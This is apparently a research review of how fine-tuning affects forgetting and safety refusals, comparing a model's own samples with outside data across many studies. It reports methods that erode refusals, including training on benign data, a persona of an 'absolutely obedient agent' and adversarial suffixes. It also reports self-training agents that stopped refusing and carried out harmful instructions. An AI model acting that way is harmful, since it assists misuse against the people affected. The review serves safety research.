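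Frozen samples directly preserve the model's behavior only on the prompts they answer. A set of answers to cooking questions contains no direct information about how the model used to respond to requests for malware, so training on it can protect that behavior only indirectly, through weights the model uses for both kinds of prompt.

Researchers at Thinking Machines used a model's own samples to preserve its chat abilities. Training Qwen3-8B on company documents cut its instruction-following score from 85% to 45%. When 30% of the training data consisted of chat responses written by the original Qwen3-8B, the score was 79%. Responses from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved chat abilities less well, which suggests that matching the model's own policy mattered more than the quality of the text.

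A stored set is also finite, so training on it pulls the model toward those particular responses, which only roughly represent the policy that generated them. If developers draw five responses to the 80/20 prompt, there is a 33% chance that none is a refusal. Repeated training on those five would then push the probability of refusing toward zero.

Apart from noise and the effect of token averaging, training changes a model systematically only if the training responses follow a different distribution from the current model's outputs. This happens when developers filter or reward some responses, when the model writes or scores responses under a different prompt from the one used in training, or when the model has changed since it wrote them.

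### Learning a task with as little change as possible

Developers want some change, since a model whose updates were all zero would learn nothing. But Shenfeld and colleagues argue that a model that learns from its own samples avoids unnecessary changes. They call this principle RL's Razor.

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 50% of the time, solves it by method B 10% of the time, and gets it wrong 40% of the time. Discarding the wrong answers leaves 83% A and 17% B, which preserves the five-to-one ratio between the methods. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this distribution has the lowest KL(new‖old) of any that contains only correct answers. The divergence equals −log of the old success rate, here −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51. Demonstrations from an outside author who always uses method B would be just as accurate, but their divergence would be −log 0.1 ≈ 2.30.

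Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 in effect repeats this filtering. Each step reweights the model's current samples and moves the model toward the result. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, this process ends at the policy closest to the initial one among the fully correct policies the model can represent.

The proof assumes that each round fits the filtered distribution almost exactly, and that the possible policies form a mathematical family, which those of neural networks generally do not. An ordinary gradient step behaves a little differently, because it changes the original proportions of the correct responses. For a response with probability p and reward R, the average gradient on its logit is p(R − s), where s is the model's success rate. This is 0.20 for method A, 0.04 for method B and −0.24 for the wrong answer, so method A gains on method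 B even though both are correct.

A bigger problem involves Self-SFT, which applies the same filter to the initial model's samples. Perfectly fitting an unlimited supply of those samples would immediately give the closest fully correct policy, but in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, Self-SFT caused an average loss of about 17 points and moved the policy a long way. When Llama 1B learned instruction following, the KL divergence from the initial model was 52.4 with Self-SFT, 61.1 with SFT on a 70B model's responses and 2.6 with GRPO.

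One plausible reason is that learning from fresh samples slows as the model improves. As the success rate approaches 1, the factor R − s approaches zero for correct answers, so the average update shrinks. SFT on stored responses, by contrast, keeps raising the probability of their exact wording even after the model solves the problem every time. This would help explain why Iterative-SFT, which draws new samples each epoch, caused so much less forgetting than Self-SFT. It also fits the finding by Joshi and colleagues that lower learning rates reduce forgetting, since they limit how far the model moves toward the stored wording.

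*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) proves that on-policy self-distillation moves a model further from its initial policy than is necessary to reach the same success rate.

Suppose the model in the example has to reach 90% accuracy. The distribution that does so while staying closest to the original is 75% A, 15% B and 10% wrong answers, with a divergence of 0.23. A teacher given a worked example of method B might instead produce 30% A, 60% B and 10% wrong answers, which is equally accurate but has a divergence of 0.78. The extra drift need not be large in practice, since the self-distillation method SDFT caused only small losses on most tasks.

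### Forward and reverse KL

Chen and colleagues start from the link between training methods and the two directions of KL divergence, forward for SFT and reverse for RL with a penalty. For SFT, the derivation takes one step. If d is the distribution of the training responses, the loss is

−Σ d(y) log π(y) = KL(d‖π) + H(d).

H(d) is the entropy of the data, a measure of its variety, which training cannot change.

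RL with a penalty maximizes E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀), where r is the reward, π₀ is the initial policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. To see what this aims for, define a target policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

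Z does not depend on the model being trained, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π*), where π* is the target policy. If the initial model succeeds 20% of the time and β is 0.5, the target policy succeeds about 65% of the time. If β is 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues used, the target policy almost always succeeds.

The forward divergence is large when the data contains responses that the model rarely writes, so minimizing it spreads the model's probability over everything in the data. The reverse divergence is large when the model writes responses that are rare under the target. A model can keep it low by putting most of its probability on one peak, or *mode*, of the target and little on the others. Most experiments found that RL preserves old behavior better than SFT, which is the opposite of what these properties would lead one to expect.

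### The Gaussian simulations

To resolve this, Chen and colleagues replaced the language model with a probability curve over the number line. The target curve has a tall "old" peak at −3, representing existing knowledge, and a smaller "new" peak at 3.5, representing the new task. They measured how much of each peak the model's curve covered, from 0 to 1, and trained until coverage of the new peak had risen by 0.9.

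In the first simulation, the model was a single bell curve that started near the old peak. As usually expected, forward KL reduced the model's coverage of the old peak less than reverse KL did (by 0.64 versus 0.70). A single bell curve can only reach the new peak by stretching or moving, and forward KL made it stretch more.

In the second simulation, the model started with two bell curves. One covered the old peak, and the other was at 0.5, some distance from the new peak. Reverse KL moved the second curve to the new peak and left the first mostly unchanged. Forward KL also took probability from the first curve, and coverage of the old peak fell by 0.12. Chen and colleagues argue that language models, which can do many different things, are more like the model with two curves.

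The advantage of reverse KL in this simulation is limited. Reverse KL also caused forgetting when the second curve started 4 to 6 units from the new peak instead of 3. In addition, forward KL caused forgetting at a learning rate of 0.15, while reverse KL used 0.01. At 0.01, forward KL did not learn the new peak in the time allowed, and the researchers didn't test any rates in between.

The toy model leaves out much of what makes forgetting hard to predict. It has no prompts, whereas a language model has a separate distribution for every prompt and computes all of them with the same weights. In the toy model, the second curve can move without disturbing the first because each has its own parameters. The simulations also change the source of the data along with the direction of KL. The forward runs draw data only from the new peak, while the reverse runs draw it from the model, including its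 old peak.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) separated the effects of response source and KL direction in real language models. The researchers trained small student models to match larger teachers from the same family on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. The source of the responses determined which partial answers the student trained on, and the KL direction determined how training compared the student's next-token probabilities with the teacher's. They tried every combination of source and direction at two learning rates.

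Neither choice affected forgetting much. The average on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points in any combination at the lower learning rate, and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher rate. In a finer comparison on the arithmetic task, the student forgot slightly less with the teacher's responses than with its own at nearly every learning rate. Forward KL reached 71–73% accuracy on the target tasks at both rates, so using the lower rate sacrificed almost no accuracy.

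These experiments leave open whether a model's own samples protect it during RL, because a stronger teacher supplied the target in every run and the teacher's text came from a closely related model. They show that sampling from the student is not enough to prevent forgetting, and that the KL direction is a weak explanation for it. The RL results also weaken that explanation. RL's link to reverse KL depends on the penalty, but Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty usually changed little, and Shenfeld and colleagues used none.

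KL direction does matter for learning a behavior that the model rarely shows. For each token, Piskorz and colleagues give the gradient with respect to its logit, where S is the student's probability and T is the teacher's:

- forward KL: S − T
- reverse KL: S · [log(S/T) − KL(student‖teacher)]

Suppose a response can begin in two ways, with a refusal or with an answer. The student gives the refusal a probability of 0.001 and the teacher gives it 0.5. Forward KL pushes the refusal's logit up with a strength of 0.499, while reverse KL pushes it up with a strength of only about 0.007. A model that has almost stopped refusing would therefore be very slow to relearn refusal through reverse KL, even from a teacher that refuses half the time.

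### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves the policy, regardless of the training method. They hypothesize that KL(initial‖trained), measured on prompts from the new task, predicts how much the model forgets.

The strongest support comes from their small image network, which they trained hundreds of times with each method. A single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fitted both RL and SFT with an R² of 0.96, accounting for 96% of the variation in forgetting. R² was lower for other measures, at 0.93 for KL in the reverse direction, 0.34 to 0.58 for changes in the weights, and at most 0.55 for changes in the network's internal activity. In the language models, KL(initial‖trained) gave an R² of 0.71.

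*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar pattern for safety. After fine-tuning on grade-school math with a wide range of settings, models that had moved further from their starting point, measured by KL divergence, scored lower on safety and helpfulness, though larger models' scores fell less.

However, Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 across their own runs with two small models. This table gives the KL divergence from the initial model and then the average percentage-point drop on other tasks.

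| Model and target task | Self-SFT | SFT on 70B output | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
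| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO has by far the lowest divergence and the least forgetting in every row, as the hypothesis predicts. The results for the two kinds of SFT fit the hypothesis less well. On MMLU, both models diverged less with Self-SFT than with SFT on the 70B model's output, but forgot more. Comparisons between rows fit even less well, since Qwen lost 14 points at a divergence of 3.0 while Llama lost nothing at 70.6.

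Some of this may be due to how Chen and colleagues measured divergence. They estimated each figure from 100 examples. A response's divergence also adds up over its tokens, so tasks with longer responses can give larger figures, which makes comparisons between tasks unreliable. But differences between tasks don't explain the reversals on MMLU, where the task and the model are the same.

Other measures of distance have a similar problem. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), an SFT run and an on-policy distillation run moved almost equally far as measured by maximum mean discrepancy (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the SFT run retained 83% of its earlier performance and the distillation run retained 95%.

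Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why movement on the new task should damage old abilities. Their theory also does not fully match their evidence, because the theorem concerns KL(trained‖initial) while their best predictor is KL(initial‖trained).

The available guarantees concern the old prompts. For any test scored from 0 to 1, *TMS* (2026) proves that

change in average score ≤ average of √(2 · KL(trained‖initial)),

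with the divergence measured on the prompts of that test. A divergence of 0.005 on every prompt limits the change to 10 percentage points, while a divergence of 0.5 allows any change at all. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a related bound and points out that staying close to the old policy on new prompts prevents forgetting only if the new prompts are similar enough to the old ones.

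This is a serious limitation for refusals, because a model that has barely changed on math problems may have changed a great deal on harmful requests, and measuring the change on math problems cannot rule that out.

### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

The May 2026 experiments that included the pirate data suggest a different explanation. The researchers fine-tuned models on other models' answers to general chat prompts, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores on instruction following and multiple-choice knowledge mostly held up, but several models became much worse at math, especially at problems that require long reasoning.

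Qwen models also got worse after training on answers from the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the quality of the text did not fully explain the damage. Its unfamiliarity did not either, at least as measured by *perplexity*, which is high when a model gives a text low probability. Perplexity was only weakly related to the amount of damage, and lists of three-digit numbers written by another model had higher perplexity than its chat answers but did much less harm. This counts against the idea that improbable text does damage simply because it causes large updates.

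The researchers concluded that training on another model's text makes a model reason in a style it has not practiced. Qwen models, for instance, usually set out math in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, but they stopped doing so after training on answers from Llama 8B. If the problem is a change of style, the original ability should still be there, which would explain why a little training on the model's own earlier answers usually restored it. Two other results point the same way:

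- Starting a response with text from the original Qwen model improved a Qwen model trained on Llama's answers much faster than it improved Llama models.
- Two reasoning models lost less when they trained only on final answers and then reasoned in their usual way during the test.

In another experiment, the researchers added one of two labels to each training prompt, so that the model could associate the new style with just one of them. After training, the model was worse at math only when the prompt had that label. Damage to its general ability to reason would have appeared under both labels. But when they updated all the weights instead of training a small add-on, a 70B Llama model got worse at math under both labels.

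Training on the pirate data did very little harm, presumably because the models changed only their wording and kept their own ways of breaking down and checking a problem. This suggests that "style" here has to include those habits as well as wording. The researchers did not measure the habits separately, so the explanation rests partly on a judgment about which changes of style affect reasoning.

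A result from Piskorz and colleagues suggests how on-policy training might protect a model's style. They told the teacher to reason in Spanish. The student mostly continued in English when it trained on its own responses with reverse KL, but switched almost completely to Spanish under the other combinations of response source and KL direction. They suggest that after an English opening, the teacher still gives an English continuation a reasonable probability, so the student can keep its loss low without changing language.

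Reasoning style cannot explain all forgetting, because Self-SFT caused large losses with text in the model's own style. Reasoning style is a more convincing explanation for the extra harm that another model's text can cause, and it applies best to tasks that need many steps of reasoning. A refusal can be a single sentence, so there is no clear reason to expect an unfamiliar reasoning style to damage refusals as it damages math, or the model's own style to protect them.

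## What happens to refusals when a model trains on its own output?

Fine-tuning a model on text from other sources can weaken its refusals, even when the text is harmless. That makes it the natural comparison for experiments, which are needed to find out whether training on the model's own text protects its refusals.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, two chat models that already refused nearly all harmful requests. They trained both on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with answers. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote Alpaca's answers, and people wrote Dolly's. The researchers also trained Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images. Each model went through its training data once.

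The test used 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each response from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table gives the share of responses graded 5.

| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
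| Llama 2 7B, LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0% | 18.8% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, an instruction at the top of the conversation. On Alpaca, Llama's fully harmful responses rose from 1 out of 330 to about 53 out of 330. Both models became more vulnerable to requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than to most other requests.

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. The learning-rate dispute therefore applies to refusals too, and a comparison at only one learning rate and batch size may exaggerate the difference between two kinds of data.

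Qi and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why fine-tuning weakens refusals. The model may forget its safety training as it adapts to new text, or training it to be helpful may work directly against its tendency to refuse. If the cause is adapting to unfamiliar text, a model's own answers should be much safer to train on. But its own helpful answers should weaken refusals about as much as those from another source if the cause is training it to be helpful.

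Another of their experiments shows that training a model to comply can greatly weaken its refusals. The researchers wrote ten conversations in which the assistant takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" or agrees enthusiastically to a harmless request. After five training passes through these conversations, Llama gave fully harmful responses to 72.1% of the harmful instructions, up from 0%. The test prompts addressed the model by its new name, so this figure describes its behavior in that role.

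Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always make a model less safe. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the harmless datasets Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service, and the model became less harmful on average. However, OpenAI checks each fine-tuned model against its usage policies and may have added other safeguards during or after training, so the result may reflect those safeguards more than the data.

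### The same questions, answered by the model

Fraser and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a controlled test, keeping the training questions the same and changing the source of the answers. They took 14,624 questions each from versions of Alpaca and Dolly that had no safety-related questions. Llama-3.2-1B trained on the datasets' own answers in some runs, and in others on answers it had written before training began. The researchers mention no filtering of the model's answers, so the runs that used them were Self-SFT without the usual selection for correctness.

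The researchers ran each experiment for five epochs and repeated it with five random seeds, which control the randomness in training. They tested the models on 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark with 44 categories of risk. A separate model judged whether each response substantially fulfilled the request.

With both sets of questions, the model fulfilled far fewer unsafe requests after training on its own answers than after training on the supplied ones. On the Dolly questions, one epoch of training on its own answers made the model safer than it was at the start, but further training made it slightly less safe than at the start.

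These scores vary a lot with the random seed. After four epochs on Dolly's supplied answers, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. The slight final decline is therefore much less certain than the large gap between the two kinds of answers.

A single model can also respond differently to the same request. When the researchers asked one fine-tuned model to insult Asian students, it condemned the request in one response and complied in another. One response per prompt therefore gives only a rough idea of how likely a model is to refuse that prompt.

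The large gap suggests that unfamiliar text does more damage than practice at complying. But there is some doubt about which model the researchers used. They describe Llama-3.2-1B as instruction-tuned but link to the pretrained version. Meta's instruction-tuned version has a separate name ending in "-Instruct".

The difference matters because a purely pretrained model has few trained refusals to lose. It may fail to fulfill unsafe requests simply because it is bad at following any instructions. Training on the supplied answers would then make it more harmful by teaching it to follow instructions, while training on its own poor answers would teach it very little. The experiment would then show that self-generated answers failed to teach a skill, but it would provide little evidence about whether they preserve refusals.

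A capabilities test could have helped distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers measured only safety. They point out that a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

They also describe all the supplied answers as human-written, but another model wrote the Alpaca answers. This error does not weaken the result. The model's own answers did less damage than human answers in one comparison and less than the other model's answers in the Alpaca comparison.

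### Task answers in the model's own words

A model that trains on unfiltered answers to everyday questions has little to learn from them. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried to teach a model new tasks while keeping the training text close to its own style. They call their method self-distillation fine-tuning, like the later method by Shenfeld and colleagues, but it uses no fresh samples during training. It works as follows:

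1. The initial model receives a training question together with the dataset's answer, and writes its own response using that answer as a guide.
2. For math problems, a program checks whether the new response reaches the same final answer. If it does not, the dataset's answer stays in the training data.
3. The model trains on the question and the new response, without seeing the dataset's answer.

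The rewritten answers, like the pirate data, are self-generated but off-policy, so the method tests whether training on text in the model's own words is enough to protect refusals.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7b-chat on seven datasets, using nearly identical settings for the original and rewritten answers. They gave the trained models harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. In a second test, each request ended with an adversarial suffix, a string of text designed to make models comply. They also measured general helpfulness by having GPT-4 compare the models' responses with those of text-davinci-003.

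In each cell below, the first figure is for the original answers and the second is for the rewritten ones. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Safe responses to plain requests | Safe responses under attack | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 99.8 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| OpenFunctions (tool use) | 98.3 → 99.2 | 87.3 → 94.4 | 35.5 → 67.7 |
| MagiCoder (code) | 96.7 → 97.9 | 83.7 → 88.7 | 76.5 → 76.1 |
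| GSM8K (math) | 82.1 → 87.1 | 54.8 → 65.6 | 23.4 → 66.7 |
| Alpaca | 86.5 → 96.2 | 52.7 → 86.2 | 27.6 → 65.1 |
| Dolly | 81.7 → 96.4 | 26.5 → 72.7 | 22.1 → 61.6 |
| LIMA (general instructions) | 81.4 → 94.4 | 58.1 → 78.1 | 41.3 → 59.4 |
| OpenHermes (mostly GPT-4 answers) | 91.5 → 96.0 | 61.5 → 87.5 | 65.3 → 72.9 |

Rewriting the training answers made the model safer in every case. After training on rewritten tool-use answers, it resisted attacks better than it had before training. The safety gain did not come from learning less. On GSM8K, math accuracy rose from 29.4% to 31.9% with the original answers and to 34.4% with the rewritten ones. On tool use, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 34.8% and 36.6%, respectively. The model learned slightly less from the rewritten answers only on code.

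Yang and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of answers in different proportions. As the share of rewritten answers rose, safety improved, and the model's responses to harmful requests became more similar to those of the starting model. This trend makes it less likely that the gap was due to chance in a single training run.

However, the protection varied a lot between datasets. On plain requests, rewriting prevented about 80% of the safety loss from Dolly and 70% from Alpaca, but less than 30% from GSM8K. Even with rewritten GSM8K answers, the share of unsafe responses rose from 0.2% to 12.9%.

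Part of the reason may be that GSM8K's original answers stayed in the data whenever the model's own response was wrong. The format of the text may also matter. Fraser and colleagues cite He, Xia and Henderson, who concluded that harmless examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tend to damage safety the most. A math solution keeps its mathematical format when a model rewrites it, so rewriting would not remove this problem.

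The pattern held for other models and for a different way of training. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to plain requests.

| Model and training data | Before | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K, all weights updated | 99.8 | 84.6 | 88.5 |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 99.8 | 94.4 | 97.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenFunctions | 95.6 | 88.9 | 92.1 |

Whether training on rewritten answers makes a model safer can depend on the test. Llama 3 8B, for example, became less safe on plain requests but slightly safer under attack (96.2%, up from 94.8%).

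The safety scores could favor rewriting because the researchers identified safe responses by searching for keywords, such as the stock phrases that models use when they refuse. A model trained on its own text is likely to keep its usual phrases, while one trained on Dolly might decline in plainer words that the search misses. Some of the apparent loss of refusals could therefore be a change in wording. The researchers also did not tune the learning rate separately for each kind of answer. Joshi and colleagues later found that this can account for much of the difference in forgetting.

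In this study, training on the original answers damaged capabilities as well as refusals. After training on the original GSM8K answers, the model's win rate for general helpfulness fell from 66.0% to 23.4%, while rewritten answers kept it at 66.7%. Training on the original tool-use answers reduced math accuracy from 29.4% to 21.5%, while training on the rewritten ones left it at 29.1%. Multiple-choice knowledge scores changed little with either kind of answer.

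### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers also trains on the model's own text, but the prompts are usually puzzles, math or code, so the tasks don't involve refusals.

Chen and colleagues chose their two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, because fine-tuning often erodes safety. But they report the results only as part of an average over five tests outside the target task, so they give no separate safety score for SFT, Self-SFT or GRPO.

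The averages still limit what could have happened to refusals. When Llama 8B trained on instruction following with GRPO, its average score over the five tests fell by 3.4 points, a total of 17 points. If the three capability tests had held steady, the two safety tests would have lost an average of 8.5 points each. When the same model trained on MMLU or Countdown with GRPO, its average did not fall, so gains on other tests must have offset any loss of safety.

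Capability gains could have offset a moderate drop in safety scores. If the model had improved by 5 points on each of the three capability tests, it could have lost 7.5 points on each of the two safety tests without changing the average. A collapse is much less likely to have been offset, because it would take a combined gain of about 100 points on the capability tests to cancel out a 50-point loss on each safety test. The study is therefore good evidence that GRPO did not destroy refusals in these models, but weak evidence that it left them intact.

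We can conclude little about safety from the averages for Self-SFT. Llama 1B lost an average of 34.6 points after Self-SFT on MMLU, but that drop could come from a severe loss of refusals or from losses mainly in math and instruction following.

Fraser and colleagues cite work by Ang Li, Yichuan Mo and colleagues, who concluded that SFT on written-out reasoning increases safety and privacy risks even more than ordinary fine-tuning. This finding does not show that reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers would have the same effect, even when it targets the same skills, because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own reasoning.

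### Repeated self-training

Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, some self-training loops also generate the tasks. Shao and colleagues tested models from three such systems for *misevolution*, their term for harmful changes that arise as a system improves itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a fourth loop in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*. The systems differ in how much of the data comes from the model being trained.

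| System | Starting model | Source of the tasks | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute-Zero | Qwen 2.5 Base and Coder, 7B and 14B | The model being trained | The model being trained |
| AgentGen | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Unspecified language models | Unspecified |
| SEAgent | UI-TARS-7B-DPO | A separate task generator | The model being trained |
| Wang and colleagues' loop | Qwen3-8B | A questioner based on Qwen3-8B | A solver based on Qwen3-8B |

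Absolute-Zero is the clearest case of training on self-generated data. One model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them, and a program checks the problems and solutions by running the code. The model earns a reward for inventing problems it can learn from and for solving them correctly. This is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, like the GRPO runs, except that the model also writes the tasks.

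All four Absolute-Zero models were less safe than the models they started from. This was true on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000. The coding models also refused fewer of 160 requests to write malicious code.

Shao and colleagues then ran the loop themselves for 200 steps, starting from the 7B Base and Coder models, and tested safety every 10 steps. The scores fluctuated, but the smoothed curves fell steadily, which suggests that no single update caused the loss of safety.

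After the loop, the 7B Base model gave safe responses 59.5% of the time. A short round of safety training raised this to 62.75%, which was still below the level before the loop. The loop must therefore have lowered the rate by more than 3.25 percentage points, but we can't tell from these figures whether the drop was large.

If the loop makes the Base models better at following instructions, their safety scores will fall even if they refuse as often as before. The same would be true of a pretrained Llama-3.2-1B.

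This objection applies less to the malicious-code test, which counts a response as a refusal only if the model clearly declines and writes no code. Useless code therefore does not count as safe, and the Coder models' lower scores reflect fewer refusals, but it is unclear how firmly those models refused such requests in the first place.

AgentGen started from a model with much more safety training, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The system generates simulated environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on records of those tasks. The trained model scored lower than the original on a 2,000-case benchmark that covers many risks besides harmful requests.

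AgentGen's lower safety is weak evidence about self-generated data. Shao and colleagues write that AgentGen uses language models to create its environments and tasks, but they do not specify whether the trained model was one of them or who produced the records. If another model wrote the data, AgentGen would be off-model training, and the result would not be surprising.

**SEAgent** provides the most direct evidence of lost refusals. It operates a computer by looking at the screen. A separate component generates increasingly difficult tasks, and the agent learns from its own attempts, focusing on the steps that caused failures.

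Shao and colleagues tested the agent on 140 cases from a benchmark for computer-use agents, with GPT-4o judging whether it intended to do something unsafe. After training, the agent was less safe in most risk categories. In the researchers' examples, it explicitly refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before training, but did neither afterward and carried out the same instructions. The agent generated its own actions but was given the tasks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of training on its own data from the effect of the tasks.

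The largest fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues report happened without any training. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code at first, but only 54.4% after the researchers added lessons from its earlier work to its prompt. A system can therefore become less safe as it accumulates experience, even when nobody trains the model on its own output.

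Wang and colleagues trained two kinds of agents, both based on Qwen3-8B, in a reinforcement learning loop. A questioner wrote questions, a solver learned to answer them, and the solver's results served as feedback for the questioner. After each of 20 rounds, the researchers tested the agents on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, combined with an attack that searches for an adversarial suffix.

The average harmfulness of the responses rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the attack succeeded more often. The average would rise by about the same amount if six of the 50 responses went from completely harmless to extremely harmful.

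The starting score was 3.6, so the attack already worked well before any self-training. The experiment therefore measures how much further a weak defense deteriorated. It does not show whether the model still refused plain harmful requests.

Wang and colleagues also tested a system that stored summaries of the agents' conversations in a memory. It too became more vulnerable to attack, though more slowly. Like the coding agent with lessons in its prompt, it learned by collecting experience, so the result is not evidence about training on self-generated data.

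Neither study reports scores on the trained tasks alongside these safety results, so we can't tell whether the agents became more capable as they became less safe, or got worse overall. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy also fell on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so the damage in their loop extended beyond responses to harmful requests.

### Why the loops look worse

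The results from self-training loops seem to contradict the milder results from training on self-generated answers, but much of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. Fraser and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, compared training on a model's own text with training on outside text, while the loop studies compared models before and after training.

The earlier results also look worse in a before-and-after comparison. Training on rewritten GSM8K answers reduced safe responses from 99.8% to 87.1%, but training on the original answers reduced them further. The loops may also have damaged refusals less than outside data would have, but we can't tell because nobody in these studies trained the same starting models on outside solutions to similar tasks.

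The loops also reward success, whereas training on unfiltered answers to everyday questions does not. Suppose an agent sometimes declines harmless tasks and its average reward is 0.6. Declining gets a reward of 0, which is below average, so training makes it less likely. If the agent never practices on harmful requests, it gets no examples where declining is right. Shao and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that self-training strengthens a model's existing preference for completing goals and satisfying users. Neither study ran a loop without the reward to test this.

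Reward alone does not seem to guarantee a large loss, because the GRPO runs by Chen and colleagues also rewarded success. Training length is not an obvious explanation either. With their batch sizes and two epochs, those runs would have taken roughly 190 to 310 updates if batch size counted prompts, about as many as the 200-step Absolute-Zero runs or more. But Chen and colleagues started with models that had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and trained them on a fixed set of tasks.

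The GRPO and Absolute-Zero results may not conflict, because Chen and colleagues' average of five tests could hide a gradual loss of safety like the one in Absolute-Zero.

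## Are refusals rare in the model's own distribution?

The argument that self-training puts refusals at special risk depends on refusals being rare among a model's own responses. They usually are, but mainly because few prompts call for them. A model can refuse nearly every harmful request and still write almost no refusals if almost nobody asks it for anything harmful.

### Two ways to count refusals

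The *conditional refusal probability* is the chance that the model refuses a particular harmful prompt. The *overall refusal frequency* is the share of refusals among all the samples in a training set. If we count only justified refusals,

overall refusal frequency = share of harmful prompts × average conditional refusal probability.

Suppose 0.1% of the prompts are harmful and the model refuses 90% of those. Refusals then make up 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009 of the samples, or 0.09%. A set of n independent samples contains no refusals with probability (1 − 0.0009)ⁿ. For 1,000 samples this is about 0.41, and for 10,000 it is about 0.0001.

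The larger set almost certainly contains at least one refusal, but it has only nine on average. That is too few to cover many kinds of harm, given that SORRY-Bench has 44 categories of risk.

Making the model more cautious would barely change these figures. If it refused every harmful prompt, refusals would rise from 0.09% to 0.10% of the samples. If 10% of the prompts were harmful, refusals would make up 9% of the samples with no change to the model.

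Many self-generated datasets, such as answers to math or coding problems, come only from harmless prompts. Developers can then expect no useful refusals, however many samples they draw.

A self-generated training set can contain mistaken refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) give the example of a model that refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety data in which each response had a stock refusal followed by an explanation. The model then properly answered only 39% of the harmless but alarming-looking questions in XSTest. When they trained it on the explanations alone, it answered 71% and still complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Mistaken refusals in a self-generated set would raise the number of refusals but also teach the model to repeat its mistakes.

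### How often models refuse harmful requests

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, estimated refusal probabilities without sampling any responses. They compiled 22 common refusal openings. For each of 48 harmful coding requests, they calculated the probability that the model would begin with each complete opening, then added up the 22 probabilities. If a model began with "I'm sorry" 60% of the time, "I cannot" 25% of the time and the other 20 openings a combined 5% of the time, its refusal-opening probability would be 0.90.

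Across five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the probability of beginning a response to a harmful request with a refusal ranged from 0.52 to 0.92, so refusing was the most likely opening for every model. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers, the probability fell to between 0.03 and 0.07.

The measure can undercount refusals because it misses those that don't begin with a stock phrase. When asked how to blow up a house, Kim and Kim's explanation-only model began by saying that this was highly illegal and dangerous. The model clearly declined, but its response would not match any of the usual phrases.

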